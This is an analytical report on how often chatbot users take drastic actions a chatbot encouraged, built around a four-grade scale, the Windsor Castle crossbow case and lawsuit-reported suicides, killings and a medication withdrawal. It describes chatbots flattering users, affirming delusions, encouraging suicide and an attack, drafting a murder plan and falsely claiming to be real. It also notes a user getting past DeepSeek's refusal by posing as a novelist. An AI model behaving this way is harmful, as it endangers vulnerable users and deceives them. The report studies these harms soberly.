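# How often chatbot users take drastic action at a chatbot's urging

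## What is being counted, and among how many users

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. People use them to draft emails, write code and get medical advice, and quite often for company. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Since then more than a billion people have started using chatbots, and a small number have killed or tried to kill someone, harmed themselves or upended their lives after a chatbot encouraged them to. Individual cases, however well documented, don't establish what share of users do something drastic because a chatbot encouraged it.

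The rate matters for public health, since a harm that reaches one user in ten thousand calls for a different response from one that reaches one in fifty million. It also matters to people who worry about AI risk, some of whom argue that an AI system pursuing some outcome need not persuade everyone if it can find the few people who will act. Among a billion users, one in a million is a thousand people. Ordinary use mostly doesn't involve directed persuasion, in which someone has instructed the chatbot to bring about a particular belief or act, but it gives a first measurement of how few people will act.

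### What counts as a case

A drastic action is an act with grave or hard-to-reverse consequences: violence, suicide, stopping vital medication, or giving up a job, home or marriage. Buying an expensive bicycle or having a quarrel that blows over does not count. An action can be drastic without being a mistake. Someone who leaves a violent marriage at a chatbot's urging has taken a drastic action, though probably a good one. Newspapers and courts are unlikely to hear of such cases, so the known cases heavily overrepresent actions that ended badly.

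An undirected conversation is one in which neither the developer nor any third party has given the chatbot the goal of getting the user to do a particular thing. Chats on an app built to keep people talking still count, because the company has a commercial aim but no particular act in mind. Chats in which the user has steered the chatbot into a role, such as a prophet or a lover, also count, because the steering came from the user.

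Consequential compliance means that a user carries out a drastic action that the chatbot encouraged or proposed. Whether a case meets that definition depends on how far the chatbot went, for which a scale of four grades is useful. Take an invented example, a man who believes he has designed a revolutionary engine:

1. The chatbot gave information. He asks how much notice his contract requires and how many months his savings would last, and the chatbot works it out.
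2. The chatbot agreed with a belief or plan. He writes that the engine will make him rich, and the chatbot replies that the design is brilliant and his reasoning sound.
3. The chatbot encouraged an act the user had in mind. He mentions that he has been thinking of resigning, and the chatbot tells him to stop waiting and hand in his notice on Monday.
4. The chatbot first proposed the act. He has asked only for comments on a drawing, and the chatbot answers that work of this importance deserves all his time and that he should leave his job.

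If he then resigns, the case counts as consequential compliance only at grades 3 and 4. That cutoff is uncomfortable, because assuring a frightened person that the neighbours really are plotting against them may do more to bring on an attack than any amount of urging. The scale records what the chatbot wrote but doesn't measure how much difference it made, so a count confined to grades 3 and 4 will miss some cases in which agreement alone caused the harm.

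A case is weak evidence unless we know what the chatbot said and whether the user's plan existed before the chat. A full log shows what the chatbot said. Excerpts chosen by a lawyer or a reporter show only part of it, and the same chatbot may have told the user to seek help many times in the pages left out. Whether the plan already existed separates grade 3 from grade 4, and establishing that takes evidence from outside the conversation, such as earlier messages to friends, purchases or a medical history.

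One can seldom know whether a particular person would have acted without the chatbot's urging. A plan that predates the chat does not settle the matter, because many people carry a plan for years and never act on it. The question is easier to answer for a large group, because one can compare what happened with the background rate, which is how often events such as suicides or first psychotic episodes would occur among the same people without chatbots. With a billion users, that rate alone produces a great many tragedies, and some of the people involved will have been talking to a chatbot the week before.

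### Assistants, companions and the pull towards agreement

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer whatever the user asks, while companion apps offer a character to have a relationship with. Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, dates from 2017 and advertises a personal AI friend that remembers what matters to the user and gets in touch over time. Character.AI lets people talk with fictional characters. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. Laestadius (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, describes some users who took on duties towards their Replika and had come to believe that it needed them.

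Many people also use general assistants for companionship. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health. Yet only 3% of US adults say they ever use Character.ai, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Other companion apps must account for some of the gap, but hardly all of it. A count of companion-app users would therefore miss many of the people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

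Both kinds of product are prone to sycophancy, meaning they tend to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is their training. After a model has learned from text, people compare or rate its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated higher. If raters on average prefer replies that take their side, training rewards agreement along with clarity and correctness, and the model becomes more agreeable without anyone intending it. A company that judges its models by users' thumbs-up ratings, or by whether users come back, further encourages agreement.

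There is good evidence for the preference at the start of that chain. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a study in which Myra Cheng and her team put requests for personal advice to 11 language models. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Across the general-advice and Reddit prompts, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did. When the prompts described harmful conduct, including deceit and crime, the models still endorsed it 47% of the time.

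The team then had more than 2,400 people discuss interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more likely to say they would return for similar questions. Those answers also left them more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise. They rated the two kinds of model as equally objective, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery. The experiment shows that a developer who optimises for approval will partly optimise for agreement, though it did not test training.

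On the four-grade scale, sycophancy leads most naturally to grade 2, and to grade 3 when the user arrives with a plan. It explains grade 4 less well, because a model that mainly agrees needs the user to suggest something first. The distinction can blur in a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief, each reply strengthening it, until it may be hard to say whose idea an act was. Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The press calls the worst of these episodes "AI psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen with heavy chatbot use. The term is not a diagnosis, and Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without specifying an illness.

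### How many people use chatbots

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to a keynote by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). Digital Watch reports 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in August in *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. CTV News puts the figure at 900 million in late February 2026, and The Information reported in late July that ChatGPT was close to a billion.

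OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) gives the latest number, "our collective 1.2B weekly users", in a passage about opening ChatGPT to outside developers. "Collective" suggests a total for all of OpenAI's products, and ChatGPT had just under a billion weekly users two months earlier. ChatGPT alone may therefore have had somewhat fewer than 1.2 billion, though it surely makes up most of the total.

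Google counts Gemini users by the month. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), which compiles figures from the results of Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows the app growing from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to 950 million in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet reported over a billion on October 28, 2026, but the app had passed a billion by August 11, when Google published *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). A monthly count includes everyone who opened the app even once that month, so Gemini's billion represents less use than a billion weekly users would.

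The companion apps are far smaller, and their user counts are less reliable. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users around the middle of 2025, and its chief executive said they spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it (The Decoder, *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*). Replika now claims more than 42 million users worldwide without defining "users", and the figure seems to count everyone who ever signed up. In July 2023 the company claimed only 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*).

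Replika's user count in 2021 matters because the man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle that December, intending to kill the Queen, had discussed his plan with a Replika companion. More than seven million people had downloaded and tried the app by May 2020, according to the Mossel Bay Advertiser, a South African newspaper. Laestadius gives over 10 million users for 2022, so the cumulative total in 2021 was probably between seven million and somewhat over ten million.

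Replika had far fewer active users at any one time than total users. In 2023 it had 2 million active users out of a total of more than 10 million, so at most a fifth were active. If the share was similar in 2021, Replika had between one and two million active users that year, or fewer. This is a rough guess, and the true number may have been higher because the pandemic brought the app many new users.

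### Why the denominators differ

The same events will look common or rare depending on whether they are counted per registered account, per weekly user, per conversation or per user-year.

Registered-account totals include people who tried an app once in 2019, and they may count one person several times. They are especially likely to overstate current use of companion apps, because many users leave. The abstract of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, an August 2025 working paper listed by Harvard Business School, describes high long-run churn on these apps. Dividing Replika's cases by 42 million instead of 2 million would make the app look 21 times safer.

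Weekly active users are the people, or more precisely the accounts, that use a service at least once in a given week. That is a better measure of current use, but it covers only one week, and serious events build up over months. Companies sometimes leave out the period. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models reached more than a billion "active users", the statement quoted by CTV News did not include the period over which they were counted.

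Counting conversations or messages gives a different rate from counting users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of messages is lower because even a user in crisis sends many messages that contain no sign of it. Two accounts of the same data can therefore differ sevenfold, depending on which figure they quote.

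The weekly share also does not show how many people are affected over a year. Assuming the user base stayed the same, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same users showed these signs every week, to about 3.6% (52 times as large), if entirely different users showed them each week.

A user-year, which is one person using a chatbot for one year, avoids most of these difficulties. It suits rare events, and it resembles the person-years epidemiologists use for suicide and psychosis rates, so it can be compared directly with background rates. A service with a steady 800 million weekly users accumulates about 800 million user-years in twelve months. For a growing service, one can draw straight lines between the published user counts and take the average over the year. OpenAI's figures give roughly 900 million user-years from early October 2025 to late September 2026.

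A total in user-years measures time in use, so it understates the number of different people. Someone who opens ChatGPT in only twelve weeks of the year adds less than a quarter of a user-year. The total also counts a year of light use the same as a year of heavy use. At 80 minutes a day, a year on Character.AI comes to nearly 490 hours of conversation, while a year of weekly recipe questions may take less than an afternoon.

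The services' users also overlap, so adding their totals counts some people more than once. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% had ever used a chatbot, according to Search Engine Journal. Pew Research Center's figures for seven chatbots, from ChatGPT at 44% down to Character.ai, sum to 116%, so the average American who has tried a chatbot has tried about 2.4 of those seven. "Ever use" is a loose measure and probably overstates how many people use two services regularly. Still, OpenAI's 1.2 billion users and Gemini's 1 billion include fewer than 2.2 billion different people, and someone who talks to both all year contributes one user-year to a rate for chatbots as a whole.

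A rate for a single chatbot has to compare that chatbot's cases with its own users. Comscore, a firm that measures online audiences, estimated that ChatGPT received 50% of US prompts to seven assistants in June 2026, down from 70% in January. Rijo, who cites these figures, warns that Comscore disclosed neither panel sizes nor margins of error. If the figures are roughly right, dividing cases from every chatbot by ChatGPT's users alone would inflate the rate, and by more in 2026 than before.

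## The Windsor Castle intruder: what the court record shows

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old former supermarket worker from Southampton, took a loaded crossbow into the private grounds of Windsor Castle. His case is unusually well documented because a judge had to work out when the plan began and how ill he was when he carried it out. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. He was the first person in the UK convicted of treason since 1981, according to the BBC (2023).

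Chail pleaded guilty, so there was no trial, but his sentence depended on his state of mind, and the judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) reviews that evidence and gives the judge's findings. Chail never testified. His account comes from police interviews, what he told doctors, and a journal that he may have rewritten to fit a particular narrative.

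### A plan older than the app

A family trip to Amritsar in 2018 left Chail angry about the 1919 massacre there, when British troops fired on a crowd of Indians. He later told a psychiatrist that in early 2021 he had come up with a plan to avenge it by killing the Queen, which would also give his life a purpose. He had come to think of himself as a Sith Lord, a kind of villain in Star Wars, and wanted to destroy old empires and build a new one.

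Between February and April 2021 he applied to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy, the Ministry of Defence Police and the Army, and began an application to the Grenadier Guards. None of these applications succeeded. He admitted making some of them to get close to the Royal Family, and Hilliard was sure this was true.

In September he searched the internet for "Sandringham Christmas" (Sandringham is the royal estate in Norfolk). He also looked for a firearm on the dark web. On 9 November he bought the crossbow online and had it sent to a workplace instead of his home. He joined Replika on 2 December, just over three weeks after buying the crossbow and nearly nine months after applying to the Ministry of Defence Police. He created a companion there and called it Sarai.

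Chail gave several dates for the start of the plan. In his journal he traced it to his schooldays, but one psychiatrist suspected that he had altered parts of the journal to make the attack look like a lifelong act of vengeance. He told another psychiatrist that he had planned it for two or three months. Even by that account, the shortest, he began planning before he joined Replika.

### What the chatbot wrote

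Chail and Sarai exchanged 5,280 messages, according to the Irish Examiner's *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late Queen Elizabeth*, or about 230 a day until Christmas Eve. Another press report gives a total of more than 6,000. Many were sexually explicit. The public has seen only a small fraction, mostly lines that the prosecution picked out or the judge thought relevant, so nobody outside the case can say how typical the published messages are.

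On 5 December Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. "Absolutely I do," it replied, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and told him he was "very well trained". According to the Slough Observer's report of the prosecution's opening, it also said it thought he could do it "even if she's at Windsor".

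On 22 December he asked the chatbot whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day, but Hilliard does not say whether he did so before or after that exchange.

But in other messages the chatbot said it didn't want him to die. On 11 December it asked Chail what would happen once he had achieved his purpose, and he said he would probably die. It answered that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot told him it would never let that happen, but it also agreed that the two of them would be united in death.

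In the published messages, the chatbot objected to Chail dying but never to him killing anyone, even though the mission was what put his life in danger. It seems to have answered each message largely in isolation, approving when he spoke of a purpose and protesting when he spoke of death. Newsio's *How AI could transform the future of crime* reports that Jonathan Hafferty, one of the psychiatrists, told the court that the chatbot's answers were "semi-random" and that the program was not sophisticated enough to detect his risk of suicide or homicide.

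Hafferty also thought the chatbot had at times seemed to give guidance about the location. Chail's journal gives this some support. He wrote that a confident voice had told him his target would be where he planned, whereas Sarai had said the target would be at a castle. Chail had searched for Sandringham in September, so the chatbot may have helped turn him towards Windsor. But "even if she's at Windsor" reads like an answer to someone who had already raised the possibility, and the judge made no finding on the point.

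### Why he gave himself up

At 08:06 on Christmas morning, Chail sent his sister and about thirty other people a video saying he was going to kill the Queen. Four minutes later he surrendered to a police officer. In an interview the following February, he said he had changed his mind while hiding in what he considered the perfect position. He said he had remembered being told earlier in December that his purpose was to live, and had realised he was not a killer.

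This account may be unreliable, because Chail gave it two months after his arrest, before he had started antipsychotic medication, and it puts him in a better light. He had also told the officer twice that he was there to kill the Queen, with the crossbow loaded and the safety catch off. Even so, Hilliard accepted that Chail remembered Sarai's words and abandoned the plan because of them. This is the most direct link the judge drew between a particular message and something Chail did.

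### Three psychiatrists on the illness and the app

Christian Brown had overseen Chail's care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, since November 2022. He diagnosed a first episode of psychosis around the time of the offences, along with autism and mild to moderate depression. Chail had long experienced figures he called angels, eventually three men and a woman, and he came to believe the app put him in touch with the woman. *Moment police stop crossbow attacker who claimed he was told to kill* (Booth, 2023) quotes Brown describing the chatbot as "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai" for Chail. Brown thought Chail was so lonely, depressed and suicidal that he would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him.

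Hafferty, who had treated Chail at Broadmoor for most of 2022, thought the illness had critically impaired his judgement and self-control. He saw the plan as a murder-suicide in which the castle guards would kill Chail and give him what he imagined was a heroic end. According to The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*, Hafferty was less convinced that Chail would have tried to kill the Queen, because Chail had expected to be shot first and was surprised to get as far as he did. Hafferty also thought it arguable that some of the chatbot's answers had pushed Chail towards the attack.

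Nigel Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, interviewed Chail for four hours and found neither psychosis nor autism. He took the angels to be pseudo-hallucinations, which a person recognises as unreal, and thought Chail could summon them at will to ease his loneliness. He considered Chail a naive and isolated young man who wanted notoriety, and thought the chats supported this reading. On 18 December Chail had asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and it had replied that it was "a robot through and through". (The next day it told him that their love was real.) Yet Blackwood too thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have bolstered Chail's intentions.

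The three psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but they all thought the chatbot could have strengthened his resolve. Their agreement carries some weight because it did not depend on the diagnosis, though all three expressed this view cautiously.

The app is also hard to separate from the angels. In his first days in hospital, Chail said that the app and a female voice he had heard since childhood were the same person. At Broadmoor, he continued to experience Sarai until after the medication began. When he told Brown that the angels had never told him to assassinate the Queen, "just encouraged him", he was speaking of Sarai and the three men together. The logs show that some of the encouragement came from the app. They do not support the headline on Booth's report, that Chail claimed an AI girlfriend told him to kill.

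### What the judge decided

Hilliard largely preferred the evidence of the two doctors who had treated Chail. He found that by 25 December Chail had become psychotic and was deluded in believing that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, when he was well, so the illness did not produce the idea. The judge said the psychosis "attached itself to his pre-existing preoccupations".

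The judge could not say exactly when the psychosis began, but put it at September at the earliest. Brown and Hafferty thought Chail was already psychotic while he was preparing that autumn. If they are right, the illness also predates Replika, and the case is not an example of a chatbot triggering psychosis in a healthy person, though the chatbot may still have made the illness worse.

Brown had recommended a hospital order, under which Chail would have received treatment and no prison term. Hilliard thought Chail bore too much responsibility for that and sentenced him to nine years' custody, with a further five years on licence (supervision after release). He also made a hybrid order under the Mental Health Act, so Chail would stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed and then move to prison. His time in hospital would count towards the sentence.

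The sentence reductions show roughly how far the illness reduced the intruder's blame. On the treason charge, the judge started from 80 months, took off 14 (about a sixth) for mental disorder, and then took a third off the remainder for the guilty plea, which left 44. He also took off about a sixth for mental disorder on each of the other two charges. He made no separate allowance for the chatbot's encouragement.

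### How to count the case

The court record makes it possible to answer two of the three questions that matter for any case. Enough of the chat is public to show what kind of encouragement the chatbot gave, and the plan clearly existed beforehand. The third question, whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, remains unanswered.

The case is grade 3 on the role scale, encouragement of an act the user already had in mind. Some of the chatbot's replies reach only grade 2, such as calling Chail's purpose wise, which is agreement with a belief. But it also assured him that he could manage it at Windsor and that he could go early, and those replies concern the act itself. Nothing published would justify grade 4, since Chail chose the target and the weapon himself and was the first to bring up meeting after death.

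Chail was buying a crossbow before he had the app, which anyone who says the chatbot made him do it has to explain. Melley (2023), in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*, describes the motive and history accurately enough, but a reader who stops at the headline will probably get the order of events wrong. Chail wrote in his journal that not much could have stopped him. But he later speculated that he would probably not have gone ahead if the Ministry of Defence Police had given him a job, which suggests that the plan was less fixed than he made it sound.

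The evidence also suggests that the chatbot had some influence. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivating factor. He asked the chatbot about timing and acted within days of its answer. By his own account, he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, so nobody who might have called the police challenged the plan. If the judge was right that one of the chatbot's remarks helped lead Chail to surrender, its many remarks approving of the attack may also have affected what he did.

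Chail had prepared so much that he would probably have attempted something against the Royal Family even without the chatbot. The chatbot may have affected when and where he did it, and how willing he was to die.

This counts as one case of consequential compliance at grade 3, in an undirected conversation. Chail did not carry out the killing, so a count of completed attacks should exclude him. But breaking into the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow was itself a drastic action, and a step in the plan the chatbot had encouraged. Although he expected to die, listing him under suicide attempts as well would count him twice.

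Existing tallies need some correction before anyone uses them to calculate a rate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, titles the case "Chatbot Encourages Man to Plot Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II", which suggests that the plotting began with the chatbot. The newspaper report stored there, *AI chatbot ‘encouraged’ man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023), says only that the man drew encouragement from the chatbot in the days before the break-in. OECD's *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023) says the chatbot had an "indirect role", which is closer to the evidence.

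Chail should be included in a count of cases in which a chatbot encouraged a drastic action, but listed as unknown in a count of drastic actions that would not have happened without a chatbot. Both entries rest on coverage from 2023, when the messages came up in court. He acted in December 2021, so the case should be compared with the number of active Replika users that year, probably one or two million.

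## Deaths, violence and delusions described in lawsuits and news reports

No court has examined the other known cases as closely as Mr Justice Hilliard examined Chail's. Most are known from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, or from reporters who interviewed survivors and bereaved families. There are a few dozen from between 2023 and late 2026, mostly American and mostly involving ChatGPT. In some, the chatbot urged a person on, while in others it only answered questions for someone who already meant to kill.

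### Suicides after conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began telling it about suicidal thoughts that November. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI in San Francisco, quoting the chats at length.

By their account, ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively until January 2025, then began answering his questions about methods. It told him that it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings" and that he did not owe his parents survival. It offered to draft a note and praised the plan. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plan so that somebody would stop him, the chatbot urged him to keep it out of sight.

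OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and that he got around warnings by pretending to invent a character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. Both sides may well be quoting accurately, since months of chat can include a hundred referrals as well as the message about keeping the sign hidden. The suicidal thoughts came first, so this is grade 3 on the role scale, encouragement of an act the user already had in mind. The suit is still open.

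Christian Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses. She died in June 2025. Her family sued in California in June 2026, alleging that the chatbot stoked grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her suicide. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* (Dupré, 2026) quotes messages that told her she was "prophetic" and not delusional, and the line "This is not suicide. This is surrender." The local outlet Al.com first reported the lawsuit in July. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

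In the line about surrender, the chatbot tells a religious woman that the act itself is not what she might have feared, so the line is at least grade 3. It would be grade 4 if the chatbot raised the idea of dying before she did, but the quoted lines don't show who raised it first.

The messages in a third case are nearly as plain. A 23-year-old who had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University died in July 2025, and his family has sued. In his last conversation, ChatGPT wrote "you're not rushing, you're just ready". That message is also grade 3.

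Austin Gordon died in the autumn of 2025 at age 40, and his mother sued OpenAI the following January. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) draws on the complaint and interviews with Gordon's former partner to describe how his relationship with ChatGPT changed over the years. He began using it in early 2023 for silly stories and trivia. On Valentine's Day 2024, he told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see what would happen, and it replied that it appreciated him too. When he told it the same thing in 2025, it replied that it loved him too.

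OpenAI released GPT-4o between those two replies. Both users and the company came to regard that version of ChatGPT as too sycophantic. The change of model may explain the warmer answer, though by then ChatGPT could also remember earlier chats. The lines that Cole quotes show attachment. One of them, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do", is comfort after a breakup and hardly encourages anything.

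Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that sues technology companies, say he had no history of mental illness. They allege that ChatGPT led him, "unprompted", into philosophical conversations which persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

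That word count shows how much the chats dwelt on the theme, but not who introduced it. If "unprompted" is right, ChatGPT supplied the belief and did not merely agree with the user. The role scale fits this case poorly because it grades what the chatbot wrote about an act, while the lawyers describe a change of outlook. The case stays at grade 2 unless the full log contains more.

### Companion apps, Gemini and Meta's characters

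The first widely reported death was that of a Belgian man in his thirties, who died by suicide in March 2023 after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow, who gave the logs to the press, said he had come to believe he could give up his life in return for AI saving the planet. Eliza asked him why, if he wanted to die, he hadn't done it sooner, and told him they would live together in paradise. Chail's Replika companion had also told him they would be together after death. Chai's founder acknowledged the case, and the company began adding helpline information to conversations about suicide.

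The best-known Character.AI case is Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024. He had grown deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. In their last exchange, the chatbot asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". His mother reads this as an invitation to die. The chatbot had no evident sign that he meant anything by "home" other than what a lover in a story would mean. In an earlier exchange that The New York Times published, it had told him it would not let him hurt himself. The case could be grade 3, but only on the reading that his mother's lawyers put forward.

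His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms, and because of the settlement no jury will decide what the chatbots did. One of the Colorado cases concerned a 13-year-old girl who had confided suicidal thoughts to a Character.AI chatbot before her death in 2023.

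Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after long conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father, who sued Google in March 2026, says Gemini convinced his son that he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife while federal agents pursued him. He also says the conversations led his son to attempt an attack near Miami International Airport that could have killed many people. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times.

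If the father is right that the mission came from Gemini, the case is grade 4 and the only known one in which a chatbot directed a user to carry out a mass killing. Its grade depends on the full chat log more than any other case's does, because Gavalas and the chatbot may have developed the mission together in a delusional spiral.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to catch a train. He was going to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had flirted with him, insisted that she was real and given him an address in New York. He had recently had episodes of confusion, and his family could not talk him out of the trip. The news agency Reuters made the case public, and Meta declined to comment to it on the death. The chatbot proposed the visit and played a large part in the case, but the case falls outside consequential compliance because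 a train ride to New York is not in itself a drastic action and the death was an accident.

### Violence against others

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, who had worked in the technology industry until 2021, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. Police reports dating back to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, describe alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts.

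Soelberg called ChatGPT "Bobby", considered it his best friend and posted many of their conversations on YouTube and Instagram. It told him his risk of being deluded was "near zero". When he thought the new packaging on a bottle of vodka meant someone was trying to poison him, ChatGPT wrote that this fitted "a covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt". It also agreed with his claim that his mother had put drugs in the air vents of his car, and it suggested ways to test whether she was a spy.

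ChatGPT doesn't tell the man to hurt his mother in any of the published messages. The case is therefore grade 2, agreement with a belief, and the Economic Times overstated it by reporting that a chatbot had convinced a man to kill. But ChatGPT repeatedly agreed with his belief that his mother was trying to murder him, and of the known cases below the grade 3 cutoff, this one comes closest to it. The executor of Adams's estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

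In February 2025, a man in Readfield, Maine, killed his wife and badly injured his mother. A state psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that his wife had become part machine. The court found him not criminally responsible. This is one of the few cases besides Chail's with expert testimony. The testimony establishes heavy use and a delusion, but without the chats one can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the delusion or he merely used it while deluded.

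In the most recent case, from North Carolina, James Gates says that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to kill him. He survived an alleged poisoning in 2025 and is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on nine grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *She didn’t act alone* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his claim that the chatbot fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

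Such a plan goes well beyond information, but writing a plan on request is different from suggesting one, and it is unclear from the summaries who first mentioned killing. The word "delusions" comes from the husband she had accused of abuse. He is suing the company, not her, so she has had no occasion to answer him in that case. His account most firmly supports grade 2, and grade 3 is plausible.

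### Users who wanted only information

In several notorious cases, users asked a chatbot for information, and it did not persuade them to act. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of shooting two people dead at Florida State University in April 2025, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and what time to attack. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, and Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation. Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, had used ChatGPT to look up explosives and firearms.

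Tristan Roberts, an 18-year-old in north Wales, asked the chatbot DeepSeek to compare weapons before he murdered his mother in October 2025. DeepSeek refused until he claimed to be writing a book about serial killers. He is serving a life sentence. Police in Seoul say a woman charged with murdering two men had asked ChatGPT whether mixing alcohol and drugs could kill.

The chatbot's role in each of these cases is grade 1. It may have made a crime easier, and a company may deserve blame for that, but nobody acted because a chatbot encouraged them to. Some of the suicides are also grade 1. In the case of a 17-year-old American who died in June 2025, the most damaging published messages are the chatbot's answers to his questions about methods. Police in the Indian city of Surat found that two young women had used ChatGPT to search for information before they died.

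The complaint about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where eight people died, is that OpenAI did not report the attacker, so it provides little evidence of what ChatGPT can get people to do. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not meet their threshold for an imminent threat.

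News tallies combine these different kinds of cases. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the Gates case the tenth homicide in under two years that ChatGPT is accused of abetting. Gates is alive, so the ten include at least one attempt. The count could hardly reach ten without also including people who only asked questions.

### Stopping medication

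Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old Chinese woman with epilepsy who lived in Seattle. She felt that her anti-seizure medication slowed her thinking and asked ChatGPT about lowering the dose. Her parents say it encouraged her and drew up a schedule lasting several weeks, and that by the end of it she was taking no medication. She died of a seizure in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

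Wan had the idea of taking less, so this case is grade 3. If stopping altogether was ChatGPT's idea, that step would be grade 4. Unlike most of the others, this case shows no sign of delusion, loneliness or a wish to die. She asked a sensible question, as millions of people do, and followed the answer. Cases like hers may be especially hard to notice, because a seizure in a person with epilepsy doesn't prompt anyone to check her phone for a chatbot's advice.

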